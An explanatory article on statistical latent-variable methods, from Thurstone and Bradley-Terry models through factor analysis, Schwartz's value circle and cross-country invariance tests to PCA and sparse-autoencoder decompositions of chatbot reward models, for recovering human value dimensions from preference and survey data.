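# Latent-variable methods for recovering human value dimensions from preference data

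## Choices, preferences, values and latent variables

Latent-variable methods for recovering human values are statistical and machine-learning models that explain people's choices and ratings by a small number of unobserved quantities, such as how much a person cares about honesty, tradition or safety. Psychologists were placing handwriting samples and political opinions on numerical scales in the 1920s, and statisticians were doing much the same with taste tests by the 1950s. AI developers now use closely related models to learn which answers people want from a chatbot. In each case, researchers observe choices or ratings and need assumptions to infer the standard behind them.

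### What a choice reveals

A choice is an observed act in which someone picks one option over another. A preference is a person's ranking of particular options, which a researcher infers from choices or asks about directly. A value is a lasting concern, such as honesty or security, that gives a person reasons for many preferences.

Two people can make the same choices and have the same preferences but hold different values. Suppose two neighbours buy their bread at the village bakery every Saturday, and both prefer its loaf to the supermarket's. One goes because her parents and grandparents did, and she wants to keep the custom alive. The other cares little for custom but knows the baker and wants him to make a living. A year of till receipts would not show this difference. If the baker retired and sold to a chain that kept the ovens and recipes, only the first neighbour would still have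 her original reason to shop there.

Even the step from choice to preference can fail. A third neighbour might buy supermarket bread only because she wrongly thinks the bakery is shut. In *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, the philosopher Hausman (2023) uses such cases against revealed preference theory, the view in economics that defines preference through choice. He argues that preferences produce choices only in combination with beliefs, so inferring a preference from a choice requires knowing what the chooser believed. Not everyone accepts this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) entry, which takes preferences to be subjective comparative evaluations, also covers economists who treat a preference as nothing more than a pattern in someone's choices. People comparing chatbot replies can see that both are available, but someone who mistakes a false answer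 for a true one will pick it without caring any less about truth.

Values apply more broadly than preferences. Schwartz (2022), a psychologist known for a survey-based theory of values, holds that values transcend specific actions and situations and serve as standards for judging them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish "thin" from "thick" concepts. They call a preference thin because it only orders two options. Honesty, health and beauty are thick, since calling something honest both describes and evaluates it. They argue that a model which knows only the ordering will struggle to predict, in a way the person would endorse, how preferences extend to options nobody has yet compared.

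### Latent variables and the weighted sum

A latent variable is an unobserved quantity that a model assumes in order to explain patterns in observed data. For example, people's answers to questions about parties, strangers and telephone calls tend to rise and fall together, and psychologists explain this by positing a single trait, extraversion. The usual form of the model assumes that the trait accounts for all of the overlap, so among people with exactly the same extraversion, the answer about parties would not help predict the answer about strangers. A value dimension is a latent variable that someone has interpreted as a value. The model produces scores for options or people, and a researcher then looks at which ones score high and chooses a label such as "tradition".

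Applied to choices between options, the methods usually make three assumptions:

- A few dimensions explain a large number of choices.
- Each person gives each dimension a weight of their own. The list of one person's weights is that person's vector.
- The weighted dimensions add up to a single score for each option.

If an option x has the positions x₁, x₂ and so on up to x_K on the K dimensions, and person p has the weights w₁ to w_K, the score is

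score of x for p = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_K x_K

The number of dimensions, K, is the rank of the model. Researchers may fix the dimensions in advance or estimate them along with the weights. If they estimate both, more than one set of dimensions can fit the same choices equally well.

Philosophers have objected most to combining values in a weighted sum. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, such a sum requires strong assumptions that the values are independent. For example, the worth of a little more kindness in a reply must not depend on how candid the reply already is. That is doubtful in ordinary life, where kind words may make a lie worse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that any such sum assumes enough of one value can always make up for a lack of another. Their counterexample is a person deciding between a democratic country where she risks poverty and a secure one without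 political freedom. She may find that neither is better and that they are not equal either, which a single score cannot express.

The philosopher Robert Nozick also challenged the idea of fixed weights, holding that reasons have no weights until people assign them in the course of deciding. If he was right, a person vector partly reflects how the question was put. A weighted sum can still predict well. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves grant that score functions are useful because they are compact, whereas a list of someone's comparisons is long and gives little guidance in a new situation.

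### From scores to probabilities

People do not always pick the option with the higher score, and the same person may answer the same question differently on different days. A model of choice must therefore account for noise.

Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), made this inconsistency his starting point. He supposed that a handwriting specimen produces an impression of excellence in the observer, and that the impression fluctuates from one occasion to the next, following a normal (bell-shaped) curve around its most common value. The observer prefers whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. If S₁ and S₂ are the most common values for two specimens, the law is

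S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and r is the correlation between their fluctuations. The quantity x₁₂ is the point on a standard normal curve below which the area equals the observed proportion of judgements in favour of specimen 1.

If every pair had its own correlation, there would always be more unknowns than equations, so Thurstone worked through five cases with progressively stronger assumptions. The simplest, Case V, sets the correlation to zero, makes all the standard deviations equal and uses that common value as the unit of measurement. The law then shrinks to S₁ − S₂ = 1.4142 x₁₂. Read in the other direction, it gives a probability of choice:

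P(1 over 2) = Φ((S₁ − S₂) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. When 76 per cent of judgements favour the first specimen, x₁₂ is about 0.71 and the two specimens lie one unit apart. Thurstone thus obtained a distance on a scale from nothing but the frequency with which people disagreed with themselves.

The Bradley–Terry model, which most of the later work uses, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, describes how he and Milton Terry proposed it in 1952, after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had arrived at the same formula in 1929 while studying chess competitions. Each option i has a positive worth πᵢ, and

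P(i over j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Writing the score sᵢ for the logarithm of πᵢ turns this into

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

which is the same as saying that the log-odds of choosing i over j equal the difference in their scores. A difference of zero gives even odds, and a difference of 1 gives a probability of 0.73. In practice the choice between normal and logistic noise matters little. Bradley found that the two models "give very similar results", and once the units are matched the two curves never differ by more than about 0.01. He preferred the logistic version because it had more extensions. One of these covers more than two options by making the probability of each proportional to the exponential of its score, a rule that AI researchers know as Boltzmann rationality.

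Bradley illustrates the fitting with a taste test of four versions of one product, with 372 comparisons in all. The estimated worths were 0.11, 0.52, 0.23 and 0.14. From these the model predicts that tasters choose the second version over the first 83 per cent of the time, and they did so in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80 per cent. The model also predicts that tasters would choose the third version over the fourth 62 per cent of the time, although nobody compared those two. It can make this prediction because it assumes that one score per option is enough. In Bradley's long experience with food and consumer tests, the assumption usually held. Where it failed, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, as would be expected if preferences depended on a second dimension that the model leaves out.

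### Two people and two replies

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak short story and asks for an opinion. Reply X is blunt, with a candour of 2 and a kindness of 0. Reply Y is gentle and vague, with a candour of 0 and a kindness of 1. Ana weights candour at 1 and kindness at 0.5, while Ben weights them at 0.2 and 1.4. Each person's score for a reply is the weighted sum of its candour and kindness, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between that person's two scores into the probability that they prefer one reply to the other.

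| Person | Score of X | Score of Y | Difference | Probability of picking X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.0 | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Ben | 2 × 0.2 + 0 × 1.4 = 0.4 | 0 × 0.2 + 1 × 1.4 = 1.4 | −1.0 | 0.27 |

If Ana and Ben each make the comparison many times and a researcher pools their answers, X wins 54 per cent of the time. A model with one score per reply would put X only 0.17 ahead of Y, which suggests near indifference even though neither Ana nor Ben is close to indifferent.

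Bradley describes a 1952 case in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets. The first judge chose the pork from diet 1 in only one of its ten comparisons, while the second chose it in seven of ten and ranked it first. When the judges' choices were pooled, the diets looked much alike. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the choices depart from indifference, totaled 9.58. Only 1.07 of that reflected preferences the judges shared, and the rest reflected disagreement between them. Thurstone had recognized this danger in 1927. He thought it safe to treat a group of judges like a single observer as long as the group was not "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular elements of the specimens.

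Even when we consider each person separately, we can learn little about their weights from one pair of replies. A third person, Cleo, has a weight of 2 on candour and 2.5 on kindness. Like Ana, she scores X ahead of Y by 1.5 and picks it with probability 0.82, even though she cares more about kindness than candour and Ana cares more about candour. We need a different pair to tell them apart. If one reply has a candour of 1 and no kindness, and the other has a kindness of 1 and no candour, Ana picks the candid one with probability 0.62 and Cleo picks it with probability 0.38.

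### Reward models and two public datasets

Language model developers have to start from an embedding of each reply, a list of numbers by which a neural network represents a text, because they have no direct measurements of the reply's candour and kindness. Subtracting one reply's embedding from the other's gives the difference vector for that comparison. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to give every reply a score. Training typically adjusts the network until the Bradley–Terry probabilities fit people's choices. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly.

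This matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, because alignment work often uses people's comparisons in place of their values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. They judged that 82 per cent used preferences in place of values and that 79 per cent never defined values. A reward model that uses the same score for everyone pools different people's preferences, as the researcher did with Ana's and Ben's. Recovering the dimensions and the person vectors is one way to find out which differences that score averages over.

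To attempt that, researchers need data that record who made each choice, and two public datasets come up repeatedly. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) introduced one of them, PRISM, in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. It covers 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider that the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. The participants also described their own values in writing beforehand, so researchers can compare a recovered dimension with those descriptions. All the participants spoke English, and the sample leans towards white, Western and educated people. To sort the conversations by topic, Kirk and colleagues turned each opening prompt into an embedding of 768 numbers. PRISM remains in use, for instance in *PRISM-X* (2026), a set of experiments on tailoring models to individual users.

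Community Alignment is a larger dataset than PRISM. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) collected 233,319 comparisons, two-thirds of them in languages other than English, from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators picked the best of four replies. A separate survey covered 15,000 people in the same countries. The median annotator supplied 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM, which provides more data for estimating one person's weights. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of replies, so a split like the one between Ana and Ben can show up in the raw choices before fitting a model.

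## Value dimensions found in survey ratings

Surveys of values mostly ask for ratings rather than choices. A respondent reads a short description of someone, such as "Obeying all the laws is important to her", and rates how similar that person is to them. Researchers can learn little from one rating because some people rate everything high. Psychologists infer value dimensions from how ratings of different descriptions correlate across thousands of people, and they have relied on two methods to do this, factor analysis and multidimensional scaling.

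### Factor analysis

Factor analysis treats every rating as a weighted sum of a few latent variables, called factors, plus noise. With two factors, the rating that person p gives to item i is

x_ip = μ_i + λ_i1 f_p1 + λ_i2 f_p2 + e_ip

Here μ_i is the item's average rating, f_p1 and f_p2 are the person's positions on the two factors, and e_ip is whatever affects only this item on this occasion. Each λ is a loading, the change in the rating when its factor rises by one unit. The formula is the same weighted sum as in the previous section, where the loadings describe the item and the two fs form the person vector.

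Nobody observes the factors, but they leave a trace in the covariances between items. If the factors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, and the noise in one item is unrelated to everything else, then

cov(x_i, x_j) = λ_i1 λ_j1 + λ_i2 λ_j2

The variance of item i is λ_i1² + λ_i2² + ψ_i, where ψ_i is the variance of its noise. The full covariance matrix is Σ = ΛΛᵀ + Ψ. Fitting the model means finding the loadings whose implied covariances are closest to those in the data.

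Take an invented survey with four items, on which the ratings have been rescaled to a variance of 1 so that covariances are correlations.

| Item | Loading on factor 1 | Loading on factor 2 | Noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping family customs | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.36 |
| Observing religious holidays | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Seeking new experiences | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| Taking risks | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

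These loadings imply correlations of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.0 × 0.1 = 0.56 between customs and holidays, 0.48 between new experiences and risks, and −0.16 between customs and risks. A researcher works in the other direction, from the correlations to the loadings, and then reads down each column to name the factor. Customs and holidays load heavily on factor 1, so "tradition" is a natural name for it, and "stimulation" would suit factor 2. But "tradition" is still a guess, because "family loyalty" would fit factor 1 about as well, and the researcher would need more items to decide between them.

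The squared loadings in each row add up to the share of that item's variance that the factors explain. This is 0.64 for customs and 0.40 for risks, and the rest is noise. The loadings also predict individual ratings. For example, someone one unit above average on tradition and half a unit below average on stimulation should rate risk-taking 0.5 below average. The correlations alone do not uniquely determine the loadings, because rotating the two factors gives another pair that fits equally well. The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep.

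Value researchers often use confirmatory factor analysis, in which they state beforehand which items belong to which factor and check whether the data fit. *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used this method with 532 people. The three tradition items had loadings of 0.45, 0.59 and 0.81, so the latent variable accounted for about 20 per cent of the variation in the weakest item and 66 per cent in the strongest. Confirmatory analysis still leaves researchers some room to adjust the model. To get these results, the team dropped seven of the questionnaire's 57 items and moved another from "face", the concern with one's public image, to achievement.

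### Maps and centred ratings

Multidimensional scaling starts from the same correlations but turns them into a map. The researcher converts each correlation r into a dissimilarity, usually 1 − r, and a program places one point per item so that the distances on the map match the dissimilarities. In the invented survey, customs and holidays should lie 0.44 apart and customs and risks 1.16 apart. The program moves the points about to reduce a measure of misfit called stress:

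stress = √( Σ(d_ij − δ_ij)² / Σ d_ij² )

where d_ij is the distance on the map and δ_ij the distance it should have. No four points on a flat sheet have exactly the six distances that the invented survey calls for. The ordinal version of the method asks only that the distances come in the right order from nearest to farthest, which is possible here. The axes of such a map have no meaning of their own, since turning the sheet changes no distance. What counts is which items end up as neighbours and which end up on opposite sides.

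Before computing the correlations, researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for this in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*. First, people use scales differently. One respondent might rate four items 6, 6, 5, 5 and another might rate them 4, 4, 3, 3, though both prefer the same two items. After centring, both have 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5. Second, in theory, values guide behaviour through their importance relative to the person's other values, so the person's average rating is irrelevant.

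Centring has a large effect on the correlations. A person's centred ratings add up to zero, so with K equally variable items the average correlation has to be −1/(K − 1). For 19 values that is only −0.06, but individual pairs can move much further. If the habit of marking everything high gives each of the 19 an average raw correlation of 0.3 with the others, two values with a raw correlation of 0.1 come out at about −0.36 after centring. So when the centred ratings of two values are negatively correlated, people who care about one may still care about the other and merely rank it lower than other people do. Centring also makes a person who cares intensely about everything look the same as one who cares mildly about everything, if their ratings differ by the same amounts from value to value.

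### From Rokeach's lists to Schwartz's circle

In the 1970s the social psychologist Milton Rokeach drew up two lists of 18 values each. One list held "terminal" values, which are goals in life such as freedom or a world at peace, and the other held "instrumental" values, which are ways of behaving such as honesty or politeness. Respondents ranked the values within each list. Critics objected that some entries, such as happiness, were emotional states rather than values. There was also no theory to explain why each list had 18 entries. *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) calls such catalogues "more or less arbitrary".

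Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky used a form of multidimensional scaling to study how people's answers to Rokeach's items were related. The items formed a rough circle. In 1992, Schwartz divided the circle into ten values and explained their order by motive. Neighbours such as stimulation and hedonism are compatible, because one action can serve both. Values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, usually conflict. He tested this theory with a new survey of abstract nouns, but adolescents and people with less schooling found the survey hard. In its successor, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, people compare themselves with a described person, and the word "values" never appears.

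In the theory, values blend into each other around the circle without natural borders, like colours on a colour wheel. Schwartz wrote in 1992 that his "partitioning of the space is arbitrary" and that a better one might replace it. *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012) proposed 19 narrower values, and the current questionnaire measures each with three items, 57 in all. The table lists the values in their order around the circle, with humility, face and hedonism on the borders between the broad groups.

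| Broad group | Ten values | Nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation |
| Border | Hedonism | Hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power over people, power through resources |
| Border | (part of power and security) | Face |
| Conservation | Security, tradition, conformity | Personal security, societal security, tradition, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity |
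| Border | (part of tradition) | Humility |
| Self-transcendence | Universalism, benevolence | Universalism (nature, concern, tolerance), benevolence (caring, dependability) |

To decide which values to split, Schwartz and colleagues looked at definitions, earlier factor analyses and maps from 344 samples in 83 countries. They kept stimulation whole because the items for its possible parts (excitement, novelty and challenge) lay too close together. They split security into societal and personal security, partly because the two had different consequences. In Italy, Spain and Germany, concern for societal security strongly predicted the belief that immigration does harm, while concern for personal security did not predict it.

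That finding also limits what the circle can explain. If a person's values followed the circle perfectly, two numbers would describe them all: the direction of that person's priorities, φ, and how strongly they lean that way, R. The importance of a value at angle θ would be R cos(θ − φ). Personal and societal security are close neighbours on the circle, so the formula would give them almost the same importance, and they would predict views on immigration about equally well. The circle's two dimensions therefore leave out differences between people that matter for their opinions.

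The largest test of the 19 values used 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. In the pooled data, Schwartz and Cieciuch found all 19 in the predicted order round the circle, without a single reversal. They then rotated each group's map to match the pooled one as closely as possible and measured the agreement with Tucker's congruence coefficient, which for two lists of coordinates x and y is

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² Σy²)

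A value of 1 means that the two lists are proportional. All 49 groups exceeded 0.90 on one axis of the map, and 40 did on the other. Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines fell below 0.85 on that second axis, the usual threshold for a clear mismatch. These results strongly support the circle as a broad pattern, although the order was predicted with hundreds of earlier maps already available. Individual groups can also depart from the pattern in detail. Yang and colleagues found a circular structure among the minorities in southwest China, but it differed in some respects from the theoretical one.

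The narrow values are harder to measure than the circle. Humility's three items reached a modest standard of internal consistency, an alpha of at least 0.60, in only 4 of the 49 groups. An alpha of 1 would mean that the items rise and fall together perfectly. Achievement and the two power values were clearly distinct in only about half of the groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that the model fitted these three values worse in less developed countries, and suggest that fine distinctions between kinds of self-interest matter less where people struggle to get by.

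Researchers can also find only the values that a survey's items cover. Smallenbroek and colleagues looked for Schwartz's ten values in a Dutch panel's ratings of Rokeach's items, collected every year since 2008. They recovered eight, in the order his theory predicts, and their map closely matched one from a Schwartz questionnaire given to a separate Dutch sample. They could not recover power and tradition because no suitable item covered them. The item "freedom", which Schwartz's theory assigns to self-direction, appeared among the universalism items in all ten subsamples. Without Schwartz's added explanation, "freedom of action and thought", the Dutch respondents may have taken it to mean everyone's freedom rather than their own.

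### Comparing countries

Suppose Finns give higher average ratings than Poles to an item about obeying the law. They may care more about rules, or the translated sentence may be easier to agree with in Finnish. Measurement invariance is the property that separates these cases: a scale has it when it measures the same thing in the same way in each group. In the language of factor analysis, each country g gets its own version of the equation, shown here for one factor:

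x_ip = τ_ig + λ_ig f_p + e_ip

The intercept τ_ig is the expected rating from someone whose position on the factor is zero. Researchers distinguish three levels of invariance:

- Configural invariance requires the same items to load on the same factors in every country.
- Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. A one-unit difference in the value then has the same effect on ratings everywhere, so researchers can compare how the value relates to, say, voting.
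- Scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well, and only then do differences in average ratings reflect differences in the value. If the Finnish intercept were half a point higher, Finns would seem more law-abiding than equally law-abiding Poles.

*Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* (Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues, 2014) applies two tests to the same answers from 3,011 people in eight countries. The exact test, which requires identical loadings and intercepts for at least two items per value, had supported scalar invariance for 10 of the 19 values. Tradition, humility, face and achievement were among those that failed in every country. The approximate test allows small differences, assumed to be normally distributed with a mean of zero and a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). Sixteen values passed this test, and the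 other three, stimulation, achievement and humility, passed when the permitted variance was doubled to 0.02.

I would be wrong to read the move from 10 to 19 as nine values rescued.

 

The result depends on how much difference the test permits, and Cieciuch and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled the right amount. They also used small volunteer samples that included many students, and had already dropped nine weak items. The 49-group study, which used the exact test, supported metric invariance for three of the four broad groups of values and came close for self-enhancement, but scalar invariance failed for all four. For self-transcendence, requiring equal intercepts lowered a standard index of fit from 0.947 to 0.877, a drop seven times the researchers' limit. On this evidence, researchers can ask whether tradition goes with the same opinions in Ghana and Finland, but they need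 more than average ratings to claim that Ghanaians are more traditional than Finns.

The same problem affects the best-known map of values, which plots countries rather than values. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel based it on the World Values Survey, which has surveyed people around the world in repeated waves since the early 1980s. The vertical axis runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values. In a factor analysis of ten indicators, these two dimensions accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation between countries. According to the World Values Survey, countries' positions relative to one another have stayed very stable, while growing prosperity and education have moved populations towards secular-rational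 and self-expression values.

One objection is that the map's axes describe patterns among national averages. Questions whose averages correlate across countries may be only weakly related among people within a country, so the axes need not describe how individuals differ. Another objection is that the axes lack invariance across countries. Alemán and Woods tested both axes in 2016 on data from 1981 to 2014 and found them comparable only among a few Western post-industrial societies. In *The Index of Emancipative Values*, Sokolov (2018) examined a 12-question index that Welzel had developed from the self-expression axis. In each of ten cultural zones, at least one question had a loading that was negative, below 0.3 or statistically insignificant. Only the part about divorce, abortion and homosexuality was comparable across countries, and that was under the approximate test.

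Welzel and Inglehart reply that their critics mistake a "formative" measure for a "reflective" one. In a reflective measure, which factor analysis assumes, the latent variable causes the answers, so the answers should correlate. In a formative measure, the answers make up the index, much as rent and food prices make up a cost-of-living index whether or not they rise together. Welzel and Inglehart add that averaging over many people removes individual error, and that the index predicts national outcomes such as democracy well. Sokolov counters that measurement error can itself inflate correlations between national averages, and that the index mixes several value dimensions with different relations to democracy. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) called the problem overstated in *Non-invariance?*, and Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues answered in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in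 Comparative Research* that several of their arguments were conceptually and statistically incorrect. Even if the index is treated as formative, it can only summarize a country's answers, because it is then not a latent variable that explains why people gave them.

### Recovering the circle without respondents

All of these methods need people to answer the questions, but Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used only the text of the 57 items. They fed it to five embedding models and treated each number in an item's embedding as one respondent's rating of that item. Because the items share a format and much of their vocabulary, the raw embeddings were all rather similar and hardly showed the opposition between values. The researchers therefore subtracted the average embedding of all 57 items from each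 one, after which negative correlations appeared.

If each number stands for a respondent, this subtraction is the same operation as centring a person's ratings on their own average. Like centring, it makes some negative correlations appear whatever the items are about, so their presence is weak evidence. The better evidence is that they appeared in the right places. Pellert and colleagues averaged the embeddings for each of the 19 values and compared all 171 pairs with the human data. The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.74, so the embeddings accounted for 55 per cent of the variance in the human similarities. The map was roughly circular, with universalism far from power.

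After rotation, the congruence with the human map was 0.88 on one axis and 0.82 on the other. Pellert and colleagues call this fair similarity and describe the method as "on par with human data", which seems too generous. The 0.82 is below the 0.85 threshold that Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines also missed, and the 49 human groups averaged 0.96 and 0.93. Those groups did have an advantage, because they contributed to the map they were compared with. But the embedding figures come from the best of the five models. A model that other researchers had trained on personality questionnaires reached only 0.53 and 0.26.

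On one reading, the embeddings capture real psychological structure. People who value tradition also tend to value conformity and write about the two together, so a model trained on enough of their writing learns the connection. The circle has also appeared with single words, verbal portraits, and pictures and video clips made for children, which supports this reading because it shows that the structure does not depend on one set of sentences. The values also predict self-reported behaviour. Yang and colleagues asked people how often they had done 85 everyday things in the past year, and 13 of the 19 values correlated most strongly with the behaviour expected to express them or a neighbouring value.

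On the other reading, the survey structure partly reflects similar wording. Someone who has agreed that caring for nature is important will probably agree that protecting the natural environment is too, if only because the sentences mean nearly the same thing. Schwartz and Cieciuch's data contain signs of this. In 13 of the 49 groups, the items about having ambitions and being successful correlated more than their shared value could explain. The researchers noted that these two items were closer in meaning to each other than to the third achievement item, about having people recognize one's achievements. People who sort value words by similarity of meaning, without saying what matters to them, also produce an arrangement much like Schwartz's.

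The two readings are compatible, and the embedding study cannot show how much each contributes, because the human and machine results come from the same 57 sentences. The questionnaire is also freely available online, so it may have been in the models' training data, together with accounts of the theory. Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much, since they gave the models no information about what they were looking for. But a model trained on accounts of the theory could place the items accordingly without that information. Unpublished items would be a better test, especially pairs that are worded alike but serve opposing motives. If people's ratings separated such a pair and the embeddings did not, the difference could not come from wording.

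For now, survey ratings provide at least one thing that item embeddings lack, information about individual people. A researcher can use a person's ratings to estimate how much tradition or security matters to them and check the estimate against what they do. Embeddings describe only the items, so even a perfect map of the 19 values would leave every person vector unknown.

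## Value dimensions found in comparisons between two options

Two chatbot replies usually differ in several ways at once, and nobody has decided what a choice between them is about, whereas the writer of a survey decides what each item is about. One reply may be longer, blunter and better organized than the other, and also take a different view of religion. Researchers have to find out what the differences are before they can ask which ones people care about.

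### Preferences as directions

A typical reward model computes a reply's score as a weighted sum of the numbers in its embedding h, s = w·h, where w is the list of weights. For replies A and B, the difference in scores is

s_A − s_B = w·h_A − w·h_B = w·z, where z = h_A − h_B

Bradley–Terry probabilities depend only on the difference between the two replies' scores, so the embeddings matter only through their difference vector z. Whatever the replies share, such as their topic, largely cancels in the subtraction. The weights w can be pictured as a direction in the same space, since w·z is large when z points the same way as w. On this view, a dimension is a direction in which replies can differ. The difference vector is still the usual starting point, as in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026).

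### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. These directions are the eigenvectors v of the covariance matrix Σ, which satisfy Σv = λv, where λ is the variance along v.

Eigenvectors of Σ with different eigenvalues are at right angles because Σ is symmetric. If Σu = λu and Σv = μv, then λ(u·v) = (Σu)·v = u·(Σv) = μ(u·v), so u·v must be zero when λ and μ differ.

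Human values need not be at right angles to each other, as principal components are. Suppose replies differ only in candour and kindness. Each difference has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −3 because blunt replies are usually less kind. Scaled to unit length, the first component is candour minus kindness, with a variance of 7, and the second is candour plus kindness, with a variance of 1. The first runs from gentle evasion to harsh honesty and the second from replies with neither quality to replies with both, so neither component is candour or kindness alone. Ana's weights of 1 on candour and 0.5 on kindness become 0.35 on the first component and 1.06 on the second, and the model makes exactly the same predictions about her.

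In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 550,000 comparisons, some labelled by people and some by GPT models. For each comparison, they subtracted the embedding of the rejected reply from that of the chosen one. They then applied PCA to the differences and used each component as the weights of a small reward model, or "head". They call the result a decomposed reward model. Reversing an eigenvector gives another eigenvector, so PCA does not determine whether people want more or less of a quality such as humour. Luo and colleagues therefore kept 50 components and their reversals, 100 heads in all.

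Luo and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for using PCA. They centre the difference vectors on zero and look for the w that makes people's choices most probable, minus a penalty λ‖w‖² for large weights. In the gradient, they approximate 1 − σ(t) as ½ + ct for small t, where σ is the logistic function. Setting the gradient to zero then gives cΣw = 2λw, which has the form of an eigenvector equation. The link to PCA is weaker than the approximate one they claim, because c is −¼. Σ has no negative eigenvalues and λ is positive, so the only solution is w = 0. Centring has removed the average difference between chosen and rejected replies, which was the evidence of what people preferred.

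Reversing every choice in the dataset would leave the components unchanged, because it only turns each z into −z. PCA finds the main ways in which replies differ, regardless of which ones people prefer. Choices still influence the components indirectly when the embeddings come from a reward model, as in most of these experiments, because training on human comparisons has already shaped the embedding space.

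### What the components captured

Luo and colleagues labelled the heads by testing each one on comparisons sorted by attribute, such as humour or scientific rigour. The table gives the share of comparisons predicted correctly with Gemma-2B, the smaller of their two reward models. The heads are numbered from 0 in order of variance.

| Attribute | Ordinary reward model | Best head | Which head |
|---|---|---|---|
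| Humour and entertainment | 0.690 | 0.964 | 9 |
| User-friendliness | 0.506 | 0.798 | 9 and 26 |
| Narrative and storytelling | 0.662 | 0.825 | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 0.817 | 0.885 | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 0.881 | 0.881 | 34 |
| Safety | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0 and 8 |

Choosing the best of 100 heads inflates its score. Even if every head predicted at random, the best would probably get about 0.64 on a test of 80 comparisons, roughly the size of the smaller tests here. Head 9 scored far higher than that on humour, but it also did best on user-friendliness, so "humour" may be too narrow a name for it. No head beat the ordinary model on safety, and one of the two best heads in that category was head 0, which also did best overall. Luo and colleagues did not examine the heads by hand, so the names come entirely from the test categories. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language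 Models* (2026) recommends checking such labels with people, since a component can predict comparisons well without being a stable value.

For a new user, the method needs only a few comparisons. It measures how badly each head i predicts them, as an average loss L_i, and gives the head the weight

k_i = e^(−L_i) / Σ_j e^(−L_j)

The user's direction is the weighted sum of all the heads. If a head has a loss of 0.4 and its reversal has a loss of 1.1, the first gets twice the weight of the second. The two heads point in opposite directions, so half of the first head's weight cancels out and the other half counts towards the user's preference.

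Each "user" in the experiments was an attribute, not a person. With five comparisons per attribute, the recombined components raised Gemma-2B's average accuracy from 0.714 to 0.900. But 100 random directions, recombined in the same way, reached 0.848, nearly three-quarters of the improvement. A few examples are apparently enough to pick out random directions that happen to predict an attribute. The components had a clearer advantage with the larger Llama3-8B, reaching 0.931, compared with 0.875 for the better set of random directions and 0.844 for the ordinary model. With embeddings from a language model that was not a reward model, the components scored 0.796 and the random directions 0.630. The components therefore seem to contain useful structure, but good predictions for a new user are weak evidence that any one component is meaningful.

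### Sparse autoencoders

PCA gives every pair of replies a position on every component, which makes single components hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder instead tries to describe each pair with a handful of features from a longer list. An encoder turns the difference vector z into feature activations a and sets all but the largest to zero. A decoder then tries to rebuild z from what is left:

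a = TopK(W_enc(z − b)), ẑ = W_dec a + b

Training adjusts both matrices and the offset b to reduce the error ‖z − ẑ‖². For one pair, the result might be 2.0 on "uses lists", −1.5 on "mentions sustainability", and zero on every other feature, meaning that reply A has more lists and reply B says more about sustainability. The features need not be at right angles, so the model can include two related ones, such as refusing and hedging.

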